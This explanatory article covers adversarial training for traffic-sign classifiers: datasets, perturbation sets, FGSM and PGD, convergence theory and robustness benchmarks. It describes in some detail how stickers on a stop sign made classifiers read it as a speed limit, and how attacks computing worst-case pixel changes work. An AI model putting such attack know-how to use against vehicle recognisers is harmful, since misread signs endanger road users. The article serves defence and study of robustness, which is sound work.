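# Adversarial training as a defence for traffic-sign recognition

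## What does a traffic-sign recogniser do, and what makes it misread a sign?

A traffic-sign recogniser reads road signs from a vehicle's camera images. Carmakers began selling the technology around 2009 as a driver aid that showed the current speed limit on the dashboard, and automated vehicles now use it to work out where to stop, give way or slow down. Deep neural networks do almost all of this work (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*), and other sensors offer little backup. A laser scanner measures shape and distance, so it cannot correct a misread symbol, although a stored map can supply some speed limits.

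Traffic-sign recognition networks do about as well as people on ordinary photographs of signs. But they also misread pictures that no person would get wrong, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it, or one whose pixel values have been changed by amounts too small to notice. In adversarial training, a widely studied defence, engineers use a computer to find alterations that make the network misread images, then train the network on those altered images. This protects it only against the kinds of alteration the engineers anticipated, so its value on the road depends on whether those alterations resemble what happens to real signs.

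### From camera frame to label

In a traffic-sign recogniser, a detector searches each camera frame for regions that contain a sign, and a classifier decides which sign each region shows. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version. The software smooths the frame, extracts the edges and looks for circles among them. It then crops the region it has found and resizes the crop to the classifier's input size. The classifier returns a confidence score for every class of sign. If the highest score is above a threshold, the system reports that class; otherwise, it discards the detection as a false alarm. Newer systems use a neural network for the detector as well, but they crop, resize and score in much the same way.

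The classifier receives an image of a sign as a block of numbers. A 32 × 32 crop has 3,072 of them, because each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The network turns these numbers into class probabilities that add up to 1. A clear stop sign might get 0.97 for "stop", with the rest spread over other classes. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a stop sign, the loss is 0.03 if "stop" gets 0.97 and 3.0 if it gets 0.05.

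Resizing can also degrade the image. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, ran a competition in which leading entrants scaled every crop to 32 × 32 or 48 × 48 pixels. They noted that this removes detail from pictures of nearby signs and adds artefacts to pictures of distant ones. Current classifiers often take 224 × 224 pixels, which keeps more detail in close signs, but a distant sign that covers 15 pixels of the camera frame gains no detail when software enlarges it.

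### The three main sets of sign images

Nearly all the experiments on robust sign recognition use one of three collections.

| | GTSRB | LISA | CURE-TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Germany | United States | Belgium and a driving simulator |
| Classes | 43 | 47 | 14 |
| Sign images | 51,840 | 7,855 | 2,206,106 |
| Sign size in pixels | 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 | 6 × 6 to 167 × 168 | 3 × 7 to 206 × 277 |
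| Conditions | Daytime video from 2010 | Several cameras, some greyscale | Weather and camera faults at five levels |

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is the dataset used in the competition. Stallkamp and colleagues took its images from about ten hours of video, keeping 30 of each physical sign as the car drove up to it. The winning entry, a committee of convolutional neural networks, labelled 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average person and 99.22% for the best individual. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single right-of-way sign, which was so overexposed in half its images that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more errors, though people found these images easy.

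UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* is much smaller, with signs marked on 6,610 video frames. Researchers often drop classes that have very few examples.

Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built the third set, *CURE-TSR*, because the older ones gave no control over viewing conditions. They took Belgian street video and simulator footage and used visual-effects software to add rain, snow, haze, darkness, blur, dirt on the lens and other faults at five levels of severity each. They trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 clean images and tested them on 200,040 degraded ones. Codec errors, which scramble the position of parts of the picture, cut accuracy by at least 30% even at the mildest level. Severe blur and overexposure cut it by at least 27%. Darkening reduced accuracy by only a few percent, because the classifiers rescaled brightness first. The classifiers were small and weak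 by present standards, so the ranking of conditions is more useful than the exact drops in accuracy.

The three sets are also small compared with current ones. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million images in 454 classes from around the world, including some augmented copies. The best of the 19 models in their main comparison was CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. It reached 95.3% overall and 93.1% on crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. They caution that high accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee reliable reading on the road. Attack research still mostly uses GTSRB and LISA.

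### Changes that someone computes

In 2013, research groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier fail. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines these as inputs that resemble an original sample but shift the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an original. This includes a shop logo that Sitawarin and colleagues altered until a classifier labelled it a speed limit. The broader definition suits road signs better because people driving past a sign have no undamaged original to compare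 it with.

A defence needs something more exact to aim at, and this is the perturbation set: all the changes that the classifier is meant to withstand. Write x for a clean picture of a stop sign and x + δ for the altered one, where δ lists the change to each of the 3,072 values. The commonest choice puts a ceiling ε on the largest single change:

Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}, where ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

This is the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 8, a red value of 180 on the stop sign may end up anywhere between 172 and 188, and every other value in the picture may move by up to 8 as well, each in its own direction. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall length of the change instead:

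‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

Two changes of about the same size in the ℓ2 norm can differ greatly in the ℓ∞ norm. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 gives an ℓ2 length of 8 × √3072, or about 443, and an ℓ∞ length of 8. Changing only one pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 length of 255 × √3, or about 442, but an ℓ∞ length of 255.

This is already a problem when defending against stickers. A white sticker on red paint changes some pixel values by roughly 200. An ℓ∞ set with ε = 200 would include that sticker, but it would also allow an attacker to repaint most of the stop sign as a different sign, and no classifier should be expected to recognise the original after that.

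Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier itself, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit pictures of signs and see the classifier's answers. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box attacks on cars are plausible because an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and train a close copy of its classifier. NIST gives a different reason for studying white-box attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst adversary. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier reads a stop sign as the class the attacker picked, such as Speed Limit 45, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier reads it as anything other than "stop".

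Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack. If a classifier gets 970 of 1,000 clean signs right, and 600 right after an attacker alters each of them within ε = 8, its clean accuracy is 97% and its robust accuracy is 60%. A weak attack misses changes that a stronger one would find, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers until someone tried a more powerful method.

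### Which alterations belong together

Pixel noise, stickers, rust, snow and nightfall all change the image the classifier receives. They differ in whether someone chose the change to mislead the classifier, and in whether it affects the whole sign or only part of it.

| | Over the whole sign | In one place |
|---|---|---|
| Someone chose it to mislead | Pixel noise: tiny changes within ε | Stickers; damage or shadows placed on purpose |
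| Nobody chose it | Snow, darkness, haze, blur | Rust, dents, dirt, ordinary graffiti |

Weather and attacks call for different measures of accuracy. Weather occurs independently of the classifier, so experiments should average accuracy over the weather a car is likely to meet. An attacker looks for a change that makes the classifier fail, so a test against attacks has to search for the worst case. A classifier could read 95% of snowy signs correctly and none of the attacked ones. Temel and colleagues also distinguish the two, calling adversarial examples "inherently different from realistic challenging scenarios".

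Pixel noise is the only change in the grid that is small at every pixel. Darkness also covers the whole sign, but halving the brightness takes a pixel value of 200 down to 100, a change more than twelve times as large as ε = 8. Snow causes even larger changes because it scatters near-white flecks over paint of any colour. A classifier trained to withstand ε = 8 has therefore had no practice with darkness or snow, and any benefit it shows in bad weather must be a side effect of the training. The training doesn't cover stickers either, because they completely change a small part of the sign and leave the rest alone.

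Natural-looking damage to a sign can be accidental or deliberate. In a photograph, a scratch made by a passing lorry can look like one that an attacker carefully positioned. The same is true of shadows and raindrops, and Pavlitska and colleagues list published attacks that imitate both.

Gilmer and colleagues object to how researchers have divided their attention over this grid. They sort attackers by the changes each is free to make. The most restricted must make changes that a person could not detect. Others may change anything so long as the content survives, or so long as the result looks unsuspicious. Most work on defences assumes something close to the most restricted attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues found little in real security problems to justify that. Their objection is strong for road signs, because someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't need invisible noise when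 a sticker or paint will do. Unlike rust and snow, however, pixel noise has an exact mathematical definition, which makes it possible to train against and measure.

### Edited files, simulated stickers and real ones

The effect of a change also depends on how researchers apply it. In a digital test, they edit the pixel values in an image file and feed the file directly to the classifier. They can change any pixel, including those in the sky behind the sign, and the changes reach the classifier intact.

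A physically realisable attack is still an edit to a file, but researchers limit it to something a person could do to the actual object. Typically the software pastes a sticker-sized patch inside the outline of the sign, and it may then rotate, dim or shrink the picture to imitate different views. NIST also uses the term for attacks with real objects. In a printed test, researchers make the sticker or poster, put it on a sign and photograph it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that printers get colours slightly wrong, devices add noise, and lighting, shadow and viewing angle distort the pattern further. As a result, many changes that work perfectly in a file have no effect once printed.

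The CURE-TSR dataset tests recognisers on snow that software added to dry footage, so a good score is evidence that a recogniser can read signs in simulated snow, but not necessarily in real snow.

### The stop sign with stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) did more than any other work to make road signs the standard example in this field. The team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tried to get a classifier to label it Speed Limit 45. The classifier, a small network trained on the 17 most common sign classes in the LISA dataset, was 91% accurate on its test images.

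In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the stickered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The network labelled all 15 pictures Speed Limit 45. For the road test, they fixed a phone camera to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at no more than 20 miles per hour. The network classified every tenth frame and labelled 84.8% of those frames Speed Limit 45. When the same sign had no stickers, the network labelled it correctly in every laboratory picture and every sampled frame, so the stickers almost certainly caused the errors.

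The team repeated the test on a second network, trained on GTSRB with American stop signs swapped in, which scored 95.7% on its test set and 99.4% on the team's own photographs of stop signs. Stickers designed to make this network read the sign as Speed Limit 80 worked in 80% of laboratory pictures and 87.5% of road frames, so a weak classifier does not explain the earlier result. Other designs were less effective. Stickers that imitated graffiti lettering produced the chosen label in only two thirds of the laboratory pictures.

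In another trial, the team altered the arrow on a printed Right Turn sign. The network gave the label they wanted in 11 of 15 pictures, a targeted success rate of 73.33%, and it misread the other four as signs such as Yield. Robust accuracy was therefore zero, so any table of results needs separate columns for the two measures.

The stop-sign figures depend on conditions that favoured the attack. The attack was white-box, and the road was straight. The top label often won narrowly: from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the network gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. A recogniser with a confidence threshold might have discarded that reading, but ignoring a stop sign is also unsafe. The most favourable condition was the cropping, which the researchers did by hand so that each picture matched the ones they had used to design the stickers. When they cropped more or less at random,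 keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate on the first network fell to 70%, though 90% of the pictures still got a wrong label of some kind. On the second network, the figures were 60% and 100%. In a working car, the detector does the cropping, and whether stickers can also fool the detector is a separate question.

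## How does training against worst-case changes work?

Ordinary training makes a classifier's average loss small. Write θ for the classifier's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. Engineers would like to solve

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ]

where D is the distribution of signs that cars will meet and E is the average over it. Nobody can list every sign in D, so in practice they use the average over a training set. The software takes a small batch of images and computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. The average depends only on the images in the training set, so it takes no account of altered versions of them.

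Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change to it could cause:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, δ is again the change to the image and S is the perturbation set, so the maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of one image. The label y stays the same because a stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a stop sign. E averages these worst-case losses over all signs, and training adjusts θ to make that average, ρ(θ), as small as possible.

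The trainer chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the loss that the attacker tries to maximise. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a new change δ for every image. The attacker does this with full knowledge of θ, which makes it a white-box attack. ρ(θ) is the average of these worst-case losses over all images, so a classifier could have a low ρ(θ) and still do badly on a class that makes up one image in a thousand.

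Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of min-max problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a paper on minimising the maximum risk in 1945. Wald's rule picks the decision whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Robust optimisation applies the same rule to planning and engineering problems in which a quantity such as a load or a price may take any value in a known range. Two research groups wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem in 2015, but they approximated the attack with a single step. Mądry and colleagues later used a much more thorough search and gave experimental evidence that it came close enough to the maximum to be useful.

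### A classifier with three pixels

A tiny linear classifier shows both halves of the problem. It receives three grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1 and computes a score w·x with the weights w = (1, −2, 0.5). A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "give way". The image x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) shows a stop sign, and its score is

1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

so the classifier is right. Now an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1, or about 26 on the 0 to 255 scale. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens the two pixels with positive weights and brightens the one with a negative weight, all by the full 0.1. The altered image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) and its score is −0.05, which means "give way". The score has fallen by

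ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. No allowed change can do more damage, because every pixel already contributes as much as it can.

The trainer now takes one gradient step on the altered image, using its true label. For a stop sign with score s, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which comes to 0.554 on the clean image and 0.718 on the altered one. A gradient step of size 1 adds the altered image to the weights, multiplied by the probability of the wrong answer, 0.512:

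(1, −2, 0.5) + 0.512 × (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) ≈ (1.256, −1.795, 0.756)

With these weights, the clean image scores 0.669. The attacker can now lower the score by at most 0.381, to about 0.288, so the classifier outputs "stop" for any change within the limit. The worst-case loss has fallen from 0.718 to 0.559.

An ordinary step on the clean image would also have corrected the result for this sign, with a worst case of 0.256. The two steps differ mainly in their effect on the middle weight, which helped the attacker most. Because the middle pixel is brighter in the altered image, the adversarial step shrinks that weight from −2 to −1.795, while the ordinary step shrinks it only to −1.872. The advantage is small after one step, but training repeats the step many thousands of times.

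Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the general formula for this kind of classifier. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier has no constant term, the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x))

They also used the linear case to explain why tiny changes do so much damage to real images, which have far more than three pixels. If a linear classifier takes the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour crop and gives each a weight of size 0.01, an attacker with ε = 8, or 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, can move its score by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.017. A change too small to see can therefore outweigh the evidence in the picture if the attacker computes the sign of the change to each value.

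### One step or many

Neural networks are not linear, and no simple formula gives the worst change to their input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear near the image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. This gives the exact worst-case change for the three-pixel classifier. For a network it only estimates that change, but it needs just one gradient computation.

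Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM-altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an undefended network of the same kind. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misread at least 86.2% of the FGSM images, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

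Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, because the slope of the loss changes as the image does:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. With an ℓ∞ limit, the projection simply resets any pixel value that has gone too far. Suppose a red value in a stop sign is 180 and ε = 8, so it must stay between 172 and 188. If it starts at 185 and the gradient is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 187. The next would take it to 189, and the projection returns it to 188. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have moved, the value goes back down to 186.

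Mądry and colleagues put this search inside the training loop. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. The same loop for a sign classifier would run as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled sign images.
2. Move every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
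4. Reset any value that is now more than 8 from the original or outside the range 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image has taken seven steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and their true labels, and update the parameters once.
7. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

The altered images have to be new each time because they exploit weaknesses in the current network, and step 6 has just changed it. The random start also varies the search each time an image comes up. Each update takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one because it requires seven extra gradients.

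### Does training on the worst image lower the worst-case loss?

Step 6 holds the altered image fixed while it changes the parameters. But the worst change depends on the parameters, so a different change may become the worst after the update. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y). The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and the loss to have a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* reaches the maximum, then

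∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed on the worst image. Unless this gradient is zero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss, as it did in the three-pixel example, where the attacker had a single best change.

Several changes may also tie for the maximum. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest of the slopes at the tied changes:

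φ′(θ; h) = max over all tied δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

When several changes to a sign tie for the highest loss, a training step is certain to reduce that worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for every one of them. For example, two equally harmful changes to a stop sign might make the network classify it as a speed limit sign in one case and a yield sign in the other. An update that corrects the speed-limit error may make the yield error worse, which raises the worst-case loss.

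Madry and colleagues stated in a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one loss-maximising change reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher gives a counterexample in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. In it, the loss is θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so the trainer may pick δ = 1, where the gradient is 1. A step of size η against that gradient takes θ to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η, however small η is. In their proof, Madry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but |θ| has a sharp corner at θ = 0 and rises in both directions from there.

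Near-ties between worst-case changes are common in real networks, though exact ties may be rare. Cevher ran the attack on the same image from different starting points and found clearly different changes with similar losses. Since training steps have a finite size, an update against one of these changes can easily leave another as the new worst case. Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several bad changes for each image and combining their gradients into a direction that works against all of them. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. However, standard PGD training did better on networks with the usual components (rectified linear units and batch normalisation), and Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain why.

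Two other conditions of the theorem also fail. Rectified linear units and max-pooling put kinks in the loss, so its gradient jumps in places. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. The search also finds only an approximate maximum. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of S, so the update at least repairs the error that the search found. This is reasonable when the search is good, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when the search falls well short of the maximum.

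When the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for the three-pixel classifier, the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient (stated in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019), and steps of shrinking size will approach the minimum. But Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that training even a linear classifier may never converge if the attacker and trainer take turns giving their best response to each other's last move. A robust solution exists in their example, but the alternation can fail to reach it.

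The evidence for step 6 is therefore mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How close does PGD come to the maximum?

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima within S, and PGD could stop at a poor one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different changes, about as far apart as random points in S, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This happened with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

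The experiment is good evidence that one run of PGD is about as effective as another. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a narrow region of much higher loss that none of the runs reached. The experiment also found many separate maxima with similar losses, which complicates the argument from Danskin's theorem because such near-ties make a single gradient unreliable.

Small differences in loss can still matter near the boundary between two classes. More thorough searches for worst-case changes lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained MNIST network from 95.6% with FGSM to 93.2% with 40 steps of PGD, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

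A high loss is also only a rough guide to whether a change will make the car misread the sign, which is the attacker's goal. Suppose one allowed change to a German stop sign leaves "stop" with a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest thinly over the other 42 classes. The loss is 0.92, but the classifier still answers "stop". Another change leaves "stop" with 0.45 and gives a speed limit 0.50. The loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. A perfect search for the highest loss would choose the first change over the second, even though only the second causes a misreading.

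Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue for giving the attacker and the trainer different objectives. In the version that Cevher describes, the attack takes each wrong class in turn, looks for the change that puts that class's score furthest ahead of the correct class's, and keeps the most successful result. If every search is solved exactly, the attack finds a change that causes a misreading whenever S contains one. The trainer then reduces the usual loss on the changed image. This method takes more computation, since a classifier with 43 classes needs 42 searches for each image.

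### Why one-step training can fail

Training with FGSM would avoid most of the computation PGD requires, but it can produce a network that resists FGSM and almost nothing else. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, saw a sign of this problem when they trained a large network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After FGSM training, the network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered with ε = 8, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to recognise.

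Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the change in a single signed step, which produces a simple, predictable pattern. A network trained on enough of these patterns can learn to infer the label from them. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on altered ones.

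That solved the measurement problem, but the network was still weak against multi-step attacks. A network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack scored only 3.0% against a multi-step version of it at ε = 8, hardly better than an ordinary network's 1.8%. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10. Their larger FGSM-trained network correctly labelled 95.1% of FGSM images, compared with 90.3% of clean images, but 0.0% of images made with seven steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues succeeded in training against multi-step attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues had tried on ImageNet without benefit.

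The failure can also be sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then saved the network every 100 batches and found that, across the collapse, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% and the direction of the one-step attack stopped resembling that of PGD. By then the training images were far from the worst case, so the loss on them did not reveal the collapse.

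Adding a random start to FGSM can prevent this, as *SORA* (2026) notes in its survey of remedies, but it doesn't always. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with random starts, and it ended with 76.62% accuracy against FGSM and 0.00% against PGD. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In their account, which extends the idea of label leaking, the one-step changes come to carry a pattern for each class, and the network responds to the pattern instead of the picture.

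To prevent the collapse, Pan checks the network against ten-step PGD after every epoch and, if robustness has dropped, resets the parameters to a running average of their recent values. Together with a modified training loss, this worked in every run. A weaker check can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network. Anyone who trains a sign classifier with a fast method therefore needs to test it with a slower attack such as ten-step PGD.

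### Why small networks fail

Adversarial training is also harder for a network than ordinary training. In ordinary training, a classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary between classes. With an ℓ∞ limit, it also has to put every image whose pixel values are all within ε of the original's on that side. These images form a box around the original. A simple boundary that separates the original images may cut through many of the boxes, so the robust boundary often needs a more complicated shape.

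Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with a series of networks, each twice the size of the one before. The smallest had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It learned to read digits under ordinary training, but when trained with PGD it gave the same answer for every image. The network couldn't represent a boundary that went around the boxes of allowed changes, and an attacker can't change a constant answer. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. Kurakin and colleagues also found that widening their network helped, at least against one-step attacks, up to twice its normal width.

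The LISA classifier in Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign experiment was also a small network. Adding the PGD loop to a classifier of that size may give poor results simply because it has too little capacity, so a failed trial on a small sign classifier is weak evidence against the method.

### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

If the highest loss over S for a single image is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the correct class keeps a probability above one half after every change in S, so no allowed change can make the classifier choose a different class. The three-pixel classifier met this condition when its worst-case loss fell from 0.718 to 0.559.

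The average ρ(θ) gives a weaker guarantee. If some allowed change can make the classifier misread an image, that image adds at least 0.693 to the total, so the share of such images is at most ρ(θ)/0.693. When ρ(θ) is 0.07, an attacker can succeed on at most about 10% of signs, but when it is 0.7, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

Both statements depend on the true maximum loss, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. If PGD finds a loss of 0.5 on a stop sign where the maximum is 0.9, the sign looks safe but may not be. More steps and restarts make this mistake less likely, but proving that a sign is safe requires a method that computes an upper bound on the loss, however many attacks have failed.

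The statement about ρ(θ) also concerns all signs in D, while training uses a limited sample, so a network may withstand every allowed change to its training images and still fail on new images. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) showed that for some visible changes, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on new images when data are scarce, although it helps when there is enough data. LISA is small enough for this to matter, so robust accuracy on held-out signs is the relevant measure.

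The min-max problem covers only changes within S. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value, and they recommended drawing ε at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply soon after ε passed the value used in training. They found that only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active. Each cut off brightness values below a threshold, which removes small changes to the dark parts of an image. This suits digits that are almost pure black and white, but a fixed threshold would be far less useful for road signs, which appear in sun, shade and dusk. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as giving good robustness at least against the type of change used in training.

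Making S larger does not solve the problem. An ε large enough to include stickers would also let an attacker repaint the sign, and for dim photographs a much smaller ε already causes problems. If a dark picture of a 30 sign and one of an 80 sign differ by no more than 16 at every pixel value, the picture halfway between them lies within ε = 8 of both, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them.

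A better option is to choose a set S that resembles the expected damage. The min-max problem accepts any S that the software can search for bad cases. For stickers, S could hold every version of the image in which a small rectangle takes arbitrary colours. For snow, it could hold the images that a generative network produces when it adds different amounts and patterns of snow. Steps 2 to 5 of the training loop would change, but the parameter update would not. The search may become harder, though. With a rectangle, for example, the software must find the most harmful position on the sign as well as the most harmful colours.

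## How much robustness does the training give on standard image tests, and what does it cost?

When Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training in 2017, it worked much better on handwritten digits than on photographs. On MNIST, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 out of 255). Their adversarially trained network labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% after the strongest attack they tried. With ordinary training, the same network scored 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step.

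On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, their network labelled 87.3% of clean photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty, so an attacker with full access could still make it misread more than half the images. Attackers with less information did worse, leaving accuracy at 64.2% when they computed the changes on an independently trained copy of the network and 86.0% when they used an ordinary version.

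Researchers now compare their networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its entries. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under attack at ε = 8, and the most robust ImageNet network scored 62.12% at ε = 4. The newest entry dates from 2024, and the leaderboard is incomplete. It omits the 71.0% on ImageNet that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported.

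| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε ≈ 77 | Small convolutional network, 2017 | 98.8% | 89.3% | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Widened residual network, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Leaderboard's best, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | Leaderboard's best, 2024 | 78.8% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |
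| ImageNet, ε = 4 | One-billion-parameter network, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is harder to withstand than 20-step PGD, so the two CIFAR-10 rows probably understate the progress since 2017.

### What produced the gains

Much of the improvement came from extra training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers use image generators to make millions more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect by training networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss with the formula

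L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. More realistic generated images also lowered the loss.

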